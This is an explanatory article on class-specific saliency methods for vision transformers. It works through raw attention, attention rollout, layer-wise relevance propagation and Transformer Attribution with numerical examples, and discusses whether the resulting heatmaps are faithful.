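# Relevance propagation through self-attention: class-specific saliency maps for vision transformers and their faithfulness

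## What a vision transformer computes, and why its attention weights are not a map for a class

A vision transformer, or ViT, is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and processing them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Its central operation is self-attention, in which every patch collects information from every other patch. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each patch or pixel by its importance to one of the network's outputs. A method is class-specific if its map changes with the class. For a photograph of a dog beside a cat, the map for "dog" should differ from the map for "cat".

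Self-attention produces a table of weights between patches, and a saliency map can be read directly from that table. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) argued that maps made this way cannot tell one class from another, and proposed sending the class score backward through the network instead. The conference version appeared in 2021, and later methods extend their method or compete with it.

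### From patches to a class score

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer from language processing and changed almost nothing but its input. They split an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of N = 196 patches, each 16 pixels on a side. At 384 pixels, the resolution they usually used for fine-tuning, the same patch size gives 576 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours), which a learned matrix **E** turns into a vector of length D, the patch's token. In ViT-Base, the smallest of their three models, D is also 768.

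In front of the patch tokens the network places one extra token, the class token. It starts as a learned vector, the same for every image, and corresponds to no part of the picture. Its final state is what the classifier reads. The network also adds a learned position vector to each token, because self-attention by itself would treat the patches as an unordered bag. The sequence that enters the first layer is therefore

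$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1 E;\; x^2 E;\; \dots;\; x^N E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

with 197 rows, one per token.

ViT-Base then applies twelve layers, each with the same structure and its own learned weights. In the attention part of a layer, three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve only to set weights. The values are the content that moves from token to token. Writing q, k and v for the matrices that hold these vectors row by row, and D_h for the length of a query,

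$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A v .$$

The softmax exponentiates every entry and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so all the weights are positive and each row adds up to one. The entry A_ij is the weight of token j in the output for token i, and the whole matrix is called an attention map. Each layer of ViT-Base has twelve "heads" that run in parallel. Each head computes its own map, using its own learned matrices and queries of length 64. The layer then concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. For each image, the twelve layers produce 144 attention maps of 197 × 197 weights.

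The rest of the layer matters as much for what follows. In the notation of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, where MSA is the multi-head attention just described,

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

LN is LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales each token's vector to mean zero and unit variance and then applies a learned scale and offset. The added terms at the end of each equation are skip connections, which add the token's old state to the result of the operation. The MLP is a small network that acts on each token separately. It has two linear layers with a non-linearity called GELU between them. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but ReLU sets every negative number to zero, while GELU lets some small negative values through, which causes problems for the relevance methods discussed later.

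After the last layer, the network discards the patch tokens and keeps only the class token. A linear layer turns it into one number per class, the logit:

$$y_t = w_t \cdot \text{LN}(z_L^{\text{class}}) + b_t .$$

Here w_t is a learned vector for class t and b_t is a learned constant. The model predicts the class with the largest logit, and a softmax over the logits gives probabilities. The index t appears only in this final line, so every patch token, value vector and attention map is the same whether one asks about the dog or the cat.

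The class token is a convention borrowed from text models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the final patch tokens instead worked about as well once they adjusted the learning rate. A model built that way has no class-token row to read, so the simplest kind of attention map can't be made for it.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A saliency map for a ViT usually begins as 196 scores, one per patch, which a program arranges in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarges to the size of the picture. The resulting map is hard to check. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A heatmap is faithful if its scores match the real influence of each part of the image on the model's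 output.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the case of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with none. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they could recognise bad predictions by the highlighted punctuation, yet the highlights would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model and would not need one.

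In images too, a map that neatly outlines the dog looks right, but the network may have recognised the dog by its lead or by the grass. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of heatmap methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) point out that a sharp map can be unfaithful, and that a faithful one can reveal a shortcut that nobody wanted the model to use. It is also unclear what a good map should contain. Chefer and colleagues admit that one might want every pixel of the object, which suits human viewers and later processing, or only the few places that determined the decision.

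Heatmaps in general are also limited because they give each patch one score, which assumes that patches contribute more or less independently. If an ear counts as evidence for "dog" only when a muzzle is also visible, no single score for the ear is quite correct. Jacovi and Goldberg call the premise of independence the "linearity assumption" and do not endorse it. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful and ask for a graded measure of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no judgment.

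### Two maps that come straight from the weights

The simplest candidate is the class token's row of attention weights in the last layer. These weights show how much the class token drew on each patch just before classification, and the last layer is the final point at which patch information can reach it. To make the map, which the literature calls raw attention, one averages the row over the heads, drops the class token's weight on itself, and arranges the remaining 196 numbers in a grid. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI classifiers, describes raw attention as only a partial view of how information flows.

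By the last layer, a patch token has taken in content from the other tokens over eleven layers, so a large attention weight on the token at position 40 need not mean that the pixels at position 40 mattered. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) showed how severe this problem can be. They studied a six-layer text model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and found that its attention weights were nearly uniform above the third layer.

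Their remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights back through all the layers to the input. Suppose attention only mixes tokens according to its weights. If Ā is the head-averaged attention map of a layer and V holds the token states, the skip connection turns V into V + ĀV, which equals (I + Ā)V, where I is the identity matrix. Halving this sum makes each row add up to one again. Rollout does this in every layer and multiplies the results, with later layers on the left:

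$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)} .$$

The map is the class token's row of the product. Chefer and colleagues number the layers from the output, which changes only the notation. They also omit the factors of one half from the formula, which multiplies every score by the same power of two and leaves the picture unchanged.

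A case with three tokens can be worked by hand. Take a class token and two patches, and two layers with these head-averaged weights (rows draw on columns, in the order class token, patch 1, patch 2):

$$\bar{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{class-token row of } \bar{A}^{(2)} = (0.2,\; 0.6,\; 0.2).$$

Raw attention reads the last layer and gives patch 1 three times the score of patch 2. For rollout, mix in the identity first:

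$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.05 & 0.55 & 0.4 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{class-token row of } \hat{A}^{(2)} = (0.6,\; 0.3,\; 0.1).$$

Multiplying that row by the first layer's matrix gives (0.38, 0.29, 0.33), so patch 2 now has a larger weight than patch 1. Its 0.33 is the sum of three routes. The class token's first-layer attention to patch 2 contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The route through patch 1, which drew heavily on patch 2 in the first layer, contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The route through patch 2's own token contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Raw attention included the second of these contributions in patch 1's weight.

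Abnar and Zuidema proposed a companion method, attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow between the class token and each input token. A route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and routes that share a pipe must share its capacity. By the bounds in their paper, flow on a ViT-Base image would take over 400,000 times as many steps as rollout. Chefer and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it requires so much computation.

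Abnar and Zuidema checked both methods by replacing each word of a sentence in turn with an unknown-word marker and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure, averaged over 2,000 sentences, was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This is a large gain, but the model was small and the answer in this task usually depends on a single word. On a sentiment classifier built from DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, the correlations were measured against input gradients instead and were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, too low for any of the three methods to be much use.

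Dosovitskiy and colleagues soon applied rollout to images, using it for the attention pictures in the original ViT paper. They concluded from these pictures that the model attends to regions relevant for classification. They based that conclusion on how the pictures looked, which is evidence of plausibility.

### What the weights leave out

Researchers in language processing had already debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. In recurrent text networks, neither held reliably. The weights correlated only modestly with gradients, and for many inputs Jain and Wallace could construct very different weights that barely changed the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019),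 in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to how the alternative weights were constructed. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights directly, one input at a time, in a network whose other parts had learned to work with the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to match the original predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but their weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had, and mostly performed poorly as fixed weights in a simpler classifier (an F1 score of 0.70 on film reviews, against 0.905 for the original weights). They concluded that attention is "an explanation; not the explanation", and that whether this suffices depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, noted that both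 sides had relied only on experiments. They derived exact formulas for a one-layer attention classifier and favoured gradient and perturbation methods over attention weights. For ViTs, *There is More to Attention* (2025) is less critical of attention maps and uses statistical filtering to clean them.

For a ViT one can be more concrete than that debate was, because the equations show which quantities an attention map omits.

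The most direct omission from a map of attention weights is the values. Token i receives from token j the weight times a transformed value vector, so the contribution also depends on the vector's length. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured these vectors in trained BERT, the text model whose dimensions ViT-Base copies. BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token, a marker between passages that carries little content. But that token's transformed vectors were short, and tended to be shorter where the weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed very little. A map of the weights would still have shown it as one of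 the most important tokens in the text.

Rollout also leaves out the MLPs, which hold twice as many learned weights as the attention part in each layer of ViT-Base. An MLP works on one token at a time and moves nothing between patches, but it can amplify or cancel what a token has received, and rollout would score the patch identically in both cases. Rollout also treats skip connections crudely, giving a token's old state and the attention output equal weight in every layer and for every token, whatever their actual sizes. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) attributes rollout's noisy maps on ViTs partly to its ignoring skip connections altogether. That is too harsh, since rollout includes the identity matrix to represent them.

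Recent papers that use rollout tend to claim less for it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) defines "influence" as what the rollout matrix encodes, and makes no claim about exactly how the token states evolve. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses rollout because it stays close to the network's own routing matrices, but concedes that rollout does not discriminate between classes. Used this way, rollout shows where the class token's content may have come from, but not which class that content was evidence for.

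Softmax weights are all positive, and so is any product of them, so neither raw attention nor rollout can mark a patch as evidence against a class. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's test sentences, the subject, "article", calls for a singular verb, while a later noun, "systems", would call for a plural one. The model answered correctly, but both rollout and flow gave high scores to both words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, found the same weakness in models that answer questions about pictures. For many inputs, deleting the most heavily weighted image regions made the model more confident in its answer, so those regions had been evidence against it.

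Sign and class are closely connected, as adding values to the two-patch example shows. If we ignore the final LayerNorm and the last MLP, the logit of a class is the sum, over patches, of each patch's attention weight times the match between its transformed value and the class vector w_t. In this example, the matches are as follows.

| | Attention weight | Match with "cat" | Contribution to "cat" | Match with "dog" | Contribution to "dog" |
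|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.6 | +1 | +0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Patch 2 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | +5 | +1.0 |

Patch 1 supports "cat" and opposes "dog", and patch 2 does the reverse. The attention column is the same for both classes and ranks patch 1 first. For "dog", that order is wrong, and so is the sign for patch 1. Rollout changes the numbers in the attention column but still gives both classes the same column, because it multiplies matrices that the network computed before using any class vector.

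This defect is not visible in many photographs. When Chefer and colleagues masked pixels in order of their scores, rollout was not far behind their own method on the predicted class, probably because a typical ImageNet picture has one main object and any map that finds it will do. The defect is clear in pictures that contain objects of two classes, where rollout and raw attention each give the same heatmap for both classes. To separate the classes, a method has to use the logit of the class in question, either by working backward from it through the layers or by altering the image and recording how the logit changes.

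## Sending relevance backward through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a class's logit among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed it, and so on down to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues developed LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) for the image classifiers of the time, five years before the ViT. Chefer and colleagues built on it in their 2021 method, which other papers call Transformer Attribution. They had to change LRP's rules because the original ones break down on GELU, skip connections and the matrix products inside attention.

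### Dividing a score among the inputs

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a constraint and leave the exact formula open. Relevance must add up to the same total at every layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p .$$

Here f(x) is the score of the explained class, j runs over the neurons of one layer, i over the neurons of the layer below it, and p over the pixels. This property is called conservation. Positive relevance means evidence for the class, and negative relevance means evidence against it.

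The simplest rule that meets the constraint follows the forward computation. In a linear layer, neuron j adds up the contributions z_ij = x_i w_ij of its inputs, plus a constant bias b_j, to reach a sum z_j. The rule gives each input the same fraction of the neuron's relevance as it contributed to the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

Suppose a layer has inputs x = (2, 1, 3), two output neurons A and B, and no biases. A already has relevance 0.6, and B has 0.4.

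| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to A (weights 2, 1, −1) | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Contribution to B (weights −1, 1, 1) | −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Relevance from A | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Relevance from B | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total relevance | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

Input 3 lowered A and raised B, and it ends with a relevance of −0.3. The calculation leaves out the activation function applied after the sum. Bach and colleagues argue that for functions such as ReLU, which never decrease and map zero to zero, the contributions to the sum are still a sensible measure of each input's influence.

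The rule has two practical defects. A bias absorbs a fraction b_j / z_j of the relevance. And when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero and the fractions have no upper limit. If the contributions to A had been 4, 1 and −4.99, input 1 would have received 400 times A's relevance. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One adds a small constant ε to the magnitude of the denominator, but loses some relevance to the constant. The other treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives them fixed weights α and β that add up to one.

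Setting α = 1 and β = 0 produces the rule that matters most here. After a ReLU every input is zero or positive, so the positive contributions are those with positive weights, and only they receive relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^{+}}\, R_j ,$$

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. No denominator can now be much smaller than its own terms, so nothing explodes. In the example, A divides its 0.6 in the ratio 4 : 1 between inputs 1 and 2, and B divides its 0.4 in the ratio 1 : 3 between inputs 2 and 3. The totals are 0.48, 0.22 and 0.30. They add up to 1.0, as before, but input 3 has gone from −0.3 to +0.3.

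Both answers satisfy conservation, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that a decomposition that satisfies their equation is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The relevances add up to the right total, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, even for inputs that are evidence against it.

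### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for a principle from which to derive the rules. They started from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point from its value and slopes there. If the class score is zero at the reference point x̃, which they call a root point, then

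$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p),$$

and each term of the sum can serve as the relevance of one pixel. Ideally the root point is the same picture with the object removed and everything else left alone. Searching for such a picture is slow for a deep network and may fail, so Montavon and colleagues expand one neuron at a time, treating its relevance as a function of the layer below.

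A single neuron has many roots, and they are easy to find. Neuron A in the example computes max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃), which is 2 at x = (2, 1, 3). Any point where the weighted sum is zero can serve as the root, and each divides A's relevance differently.

| Root point | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), the origin | 2 | 1/2 | −3/2 |
| (1.2, 0.6, 3), reached by shrinking only inputs 1 and 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
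| (1.33, 0.67, 3.33), the nearest root | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The first row is the plain rule. The second is the positive-weights rule, which Montavon and colleagues call the z⁺-rule. Its fractions come from subtracting the root from x to get (0.8, 0.4, 0), multiplying by the weights to get (1.6, 0.4, 0), and dividing by the neuron's output of 2. In the third row, the fractions are proportional to the squared weights. Montavon and colleagues choose among the roots according to which values the inputs can take. After a ReLU, no input can be negative. The method in the second row always gives a root within that limit, but the nearest root may fall outside it.

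A heatmap is called consistent if its values sum to the class score and none of them is negative. The z⁺-rule is provably consistent for a one-layer ReLU network whose biases are zero or negative. However, a map that spreads the score evenly over all pixels is also consistent, as is one that puts the whole score on the first pixel. Requiring that no value be negative also assumes that the image contains no evidence against the class.

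To extend the one-layer derivation to deeper networks, Montavon and colleagues assume that a neuron's relevance is roughly its activation times a positive constant, which lets them repeat the derivation at each layer. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that no such constant can hold across inputs, and that one could hold locally only if the root points stayed in the region where the network's gradient is the same as at the input. They tested this with 1,000 random inputs on a small, random three-layer ReLU network. For every rule they tried, some root points fell outside that region.

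Sixt and Landgraf's more damaging results are theoretical. If the root points do not move when the layer's input changes slightly, the whole decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and root. With a root at zero, this is gradient × input, although Montavon and colleagues had wanted something more stable than the gradient. If the root points do move, their derivatives enter the formula, and a suitable choice of root points can produce any explanation. Smooth activation functions do not solve this, because each layer adds another order of derivatives and nobody knows how the resulting chain behaves. Sixt and Landgraf's example is Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but GELU is smooth in the same sense.

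So when Chefer and colleagues use deep Taylor decomposition for a ViT, they get a family of formulas with very little theoretical guarantee. They don't rely heavily on the theory. They call their approach "mechanistic" and aim for better benchmark results.

### Partial LRP, an earlier attempt on transformers

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) had already applied LRP to translation transformers to find out which attention heads mattered. They propagated relevance from the logit of the model's top choice for the next word back to the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and summed the relevance of the neurons in each head's output. They then normalised these sums within each layer and averaged them over a set of sentences. In each layer, a few heads had much higher relevance than the rest. The top head in the first layer attended mostly to the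 rarest words in the sentence.

A separate experiment by Voita and colleagues lends these rankings some support. They attached a learned switch to every head and trained the model to turn off as many as it could. On one English–Russian dataset, turning off 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a standard score of translation quality, by only 0.15 points, and the model turned off the heads with recognisable functions last. The switches did not use LRP, so their agreement with the rankings is informative, though it concerns types of head more than individual scores.

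Voita and colleagues were comparing heads, so they stopped the propagation at the encoder layer they were studying and never computed relevance for the input words. Chefer and colleagues call this partial LRP, and they tested it on images as one of two baselines. For the first, they stopped at the last attention map of a ViT and turned the relevance of its weights into a heatmap. For the second, they carried relevance all the way to the pixels with the original LRP rules. They masked pixels from the most to the least relevant and measured the area under the curve of the model's accuracy, where lower is better. Partial LRP scored 19.6%. Full LRP scored 41.9%, much worse than even raw attention at 24.0%, because it carried relevance through the whole network with unsuitable rules.

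### Negative values

Transformer Attribution starts by giving the explained class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0. Bach and colleagues had started from the score itself. The choice means that relevance is a fraction of a fixed total, so its size carries no information about whether the logit was high or low. The method then works backward with a general rule for a layer L:

$$R_i = \sum_j x_i\, \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{R_j}{L_j} .$$

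For a linear layer, the derivative is the weight w_ij, so this becomes the plain rule from the first table. It conserves relevance exactly when the layer is linear and has no bias.

For the linear layers themselves Chefer and colleagues wanted the stability of the positive-weights rule, but that rule presumes inputs that are never negative. They point to GELU, whose outputs can fall to about −0.17. LayerNorm is a larger source of negative values in a ViT, since it centres each token's vector on zero before the layers that compute queries, keys and values. A negative input with a negative weight makes a positive contribution, which the old rule would discard along with the input. Chefer and colleagues therefore look at the sign of the product. They keep every pair for which x_i w_ij ≥ 0 and divide the relevance among those:

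$$R_i = \sum_{j:\, x_i w_{ij} \ge 0} \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i':\, x_{i'} w_{i'j} \ge 0} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

Suppose a neuron has inputs (−0.1, 1, 1) and weights (−4, 1.6, −1), so the contributions are 0.4, 1.6 and −1. A rule that keeps only positive inputs and positive weights would send all the relevance to the second input. The new rule sends 20% to the first and 80% to the second. The third input still gets none, although its contribution cancels half the sum of the other two.

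The rule can also credit the wrong input when a sum is negative. This doesn't happen in a ReLU network, where a neuron with a negative sum outputs zero and holds no relevance. In a ViT, however, an entry of a value vector can be −3, the sum of contributions +1 and −4, and a later negative weight can turn it into support for the class. The rule then assigns all of that support to the input that contributed +1. The total is still correct, but that input reduced the support by making the entry less negative, while the input that contributed −4, which created the support, gets none.

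### Skip connections

At a skip connection, relevance has to go back along both branches, the token's old state u and the new result v. There are no learned weights to restrict, so Chefer and colleagues apply the general rule, which gives each branch the fraction u / (u + v) or v / (u + v) of the relevance. The two fractions always add up to one, but they need not be small. Take a single entry with u = 100, v = −99 and relevance R = 1. Since u + v = 1, the branches receive

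$$R^u = \frac{100}{1}\cdot 1 = 100, \qquad R^v = \frac{-99}{1}\cdot 1 = -99 .$$

Their sum is 1, so conservation holds exactly even though the individual values have grown a hundredfold. ViT-Base has 24 skip connections, two in each layer, and such growth factors can multiply as relevance moves backward through the layers.

The remedy is to rescale each branch as a whole. Write S for the relevance that arrives, and S_u and S_v for the totals that the general rule assigns to the branches. The normalised relevance of the first branch is

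$$\bar{R}^u = R^u \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|} \cdot \frac{S}{S_u},$$

and that of the second branch follows by exchanging u and v. With the numbers above,

$$\bar{R}^u = 100 \cdot \frac{100}{199} \cdot \frac{1}{100} \approx 0.503, \qquad \bar{R}^v = -99 \cdot \frac{99}{199} \cdot \frac{1}{-99} \approx 0.497 .$$

The relevance values no longer explode, and they still sum to 1, but the second branch's value has changed sign. It was −99 because v had pulled the entry down from 100 to 1, and now the branch gets almost half the credit for the result. The near-even split loses the direction of the branch's effect, though it is defensible as a measure of size, since two large numbers almost cancelled and neither explains the 1 by itself.

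Because |S_u| / S_u is either 1 or −1, normalisation multiplies both branches by the same factor, S / (|S_u| + |S_v|), and reverses every sign in a branch whose total was negative. At a skip connection, S_u and S_v add up to S, so the factor is 1 when both are positive. Normalisation changes the relevance scores only when the two branch totals have opposite signs.

The normalisation can still leave large relevance values in place, because each branch is a table of numbers and large entries of opposite sign can cancel in its total. Suppose the branches are u = (100, −99) and v = (−99, 100), and each entry of their sum has relevance 1. The general rule assigns relevance (100, −99) to the first branch and (−99, 100) to the second. Each branch's total is 1, so the normalisation leaves all four values unchanged.

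### Products of attention weights and values

The output of an attention head is the product of the attention map and the values. Both depend on the image, so the general rule sends relevance to both, whereas in an ordinary linear layer the weights are fixed parameters and all relevance goes to the inputs.

Consider one output entry, with attention weights a = (0.8, 0.2) on two patches whose values are v = (2, 1). The output is 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8. If it holds relevance 1, the attention weights receive

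$$R^a = \left(\frac{1.6}{1.8},\; \frac{0.2}{1.8}\right) \approx (0.889,\; 0.111).$$

The values receive the same pair of relevance scores as the attention weights, because each term of the sum is a product a·v that counts equally toward both factors. Each factor gets the full 1, so the total relevance doubles. The attention weights' share doubles in the same way one step earlier, where the network multiplies queries by keys to set the weights. Without a correction, an incoming relevance of 1 leaves the attention operation as 3, with one unit each on the values, queries and keys.

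Normalisation also corrects this. Both totals equal S, so the factor is one half, and the attention weights and the values each get about (0.444, 0.056). Transformer Attribution later uses the relevance on the attention weights to form its map. After the second product, the values hold half of the total relevance, and the queries and keys hold a quarter each.

An equal split restores the total relevance, but it is not the only split that does. Setting either factor to zero would remove the whole output, so the general rule credits each in full, and no further principle determines how they should share the relevance. One could also treat the attention weights as constants and send all the relevance to the values. The softmax between the two products gets no special treatment. In the code library that the software company Zilliz (2022) built on the original release, relevance passes through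 softmax, GELU and LayerNorm unchanged. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) soon identified attention heads and LayerNorm as main causes of unreliable explanations and proposed other rules for both.

### What the two lemmas prove

Chefer and colleagues prove two lemmas about these operations. The first is that the general rule conserves relevance when a layer adds two tensors (tables of numbers), but generally not when it multiplies them. For a product, the relevance summed over both factors is exactly twice the incoming relevance. The second is that normalising the relevance conserves the total, and each tensor's share lies between zero and that total.

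The second bound applies to a tensor's sum. It does not limit single entries, as the pair (100, −99) showed, and it prevents any branch as a whole from counting against the class. More importantly, a constant sum is weak evidence that the shares are right. The map that puts all relevance on the first pixel also has a constant sum, and so do both of the contradictory answers for input 3. Conservation is useful because it rules out some bookkeeping errors, such as relevance that doubles at every attention layer. Experiments are needed to test whether the patches with high relevance are the ones that influenced the model.

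Whether the sum of relevance stays constant also depends on which inputs are counted. The position vectors that a ViT adds to its tokens should receive part of the relevance too. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, including Chefer and Wolf (2025), found that existing LRP methods for transformers left these vectors out and so violated conservation.

The 2021 experiments also do not isolate the value of the new rules. Transformer Attribution scored 17.0% on the masking test, against 41.9% for full LRP, but the two methods also differ in how they turn relevance into a map. Chefer and colleagues tried three reduced versions of their method, one without the gradients and two that used only a single layer. None of these versions switched off the rule for negative values or the normalisation.

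The rules also do little to separate one class from another. Sixt and Landgraf explain why, drawing on earlier work that Sixt co-authored. Under the positive-weights rule, each layer multiplies the vector of relevances by a matrix without negative entries. The product of many such matrices quickly comes close to rank one, so it turns every starting vector into nearly a multiple of the same vector. After rescaling for display, the heatmap looks the same whichever class one started from. Mixing rules can help. In convolutional networks, using the plain rule for the last, fully connected layers made the maps depend on the class again.

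Chefer and colleagues found the same weakness on ViT-Base. When they explained each image's true class instead of the predicted one, partial LRP's score stayed at 19.64% and full LRP's changed only from 41.94% to 41.93%. The two classes are the same whenever the model is right, which limits how much any method's score can change, but Transformer Attribution's score improved from 17.03% to 16.04%. Its rule for linear layers, much like the older one, assigns only non-negative fractions of relevance, so most of its sensitivity to the class probably comes from the next step, which multiplies the relevance of each attention map by the gradient of the class score.

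## Turning layer relevance into a map for one class

Once LRP has run backward through a ViT, every attention map has a matching table of relevance scores, one for each weight. ViT-Base has 144 such tables, which must be reduced to a heatmap of 196 numbers. Chefer and colleagues combine the tables as rollout combines attention maps, after multiplying each score by a class-specific gradient. In a follow-up paper, they dropped the relevance scores, kept the gradients, and found that the method performed almost as well on their tests.

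### From 144 tables to one heatmap

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and a ViT-Base, Transformer Attribution works as follows.

1. Choose a class t, which need not be the one the model predicts.
2. Take the gradient of that class's score with respect to every attention map. For each weight, the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that weight alone changed. One backward pass gives all the gradients.
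3. Multiply each gradient by the LRP relevance of the same weight.
4. Replace negative products with zero.
5. Average over the twelve heads of each block, which leaves one table of 197 × 197 numbers per block. (A block is one of the ViT's twelve layers, with its attention part and its MLP.)
6. Add the identity matrix to each table, to represent the skip connection.
7. Multiply the twelve tables together, with the last block on the left.
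8. Take the class token's row of the product and discard its first entry, which is the class token's score for itself.
9. Arrange the other 196 scores in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarge it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring scores smoothly.

Steps 2 to 6 give the first of these formulas, and step 7 gives the second:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^{+}\right], \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)} .$$

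Here ∇A⁽ᵇ⁾ holds the gradients for block b and R⁽ᵇ⁾ the relevance scores. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry, the superscript + replaces negative numbers with zero, and 𝔼_h is the mean over heads.

The paper numbers the blocks from the output, so block 1 is the last block and block B is the first. Most code numbers them from the input. A programmer who copies the second formula without reversing the order will get a different matrix, because a matrix product depends on the order of its factors.

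The paper describes the network's output as a vector of probabilities, but the Zilliz library takes the gradient of the model's returned score for the class, which for most ViTs is the logit. The difference matters because the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero when the model is almost certain. The library also rescales each map before display so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A map for a class the model considers very unlikely therefore has spots as bright as those in the map for the predicted class, and viewers can't judge from the brightness how much evidence there was for either class.

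### What the gradient of an attention weight measures

A head's output for token i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight: o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j .$$

The first factor is the direction in which a change to token i's output would raise the logit of class t fastest. The dot product is large and positive if token j's value vector points that way, and negative if it points the opposite way. So the gradient depends on both the values and the class, which an attention map leaves out.

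If we ignore the final LayerNorm and the last MLP, the gradient in the last block equals the "match" between a patch and a class from the earlier cat-and-dog example. Multiplying attention by the gradient then gives the patch's contribution to the logit.

In the last block, only the class token's row of the attention matrix has non-zero gradients, because the classifier doesn't use the patch tokens that block outputs. In earlier blocks, any row can have non-zero gradients, because patch tokens can still affect the class token in later blocks.

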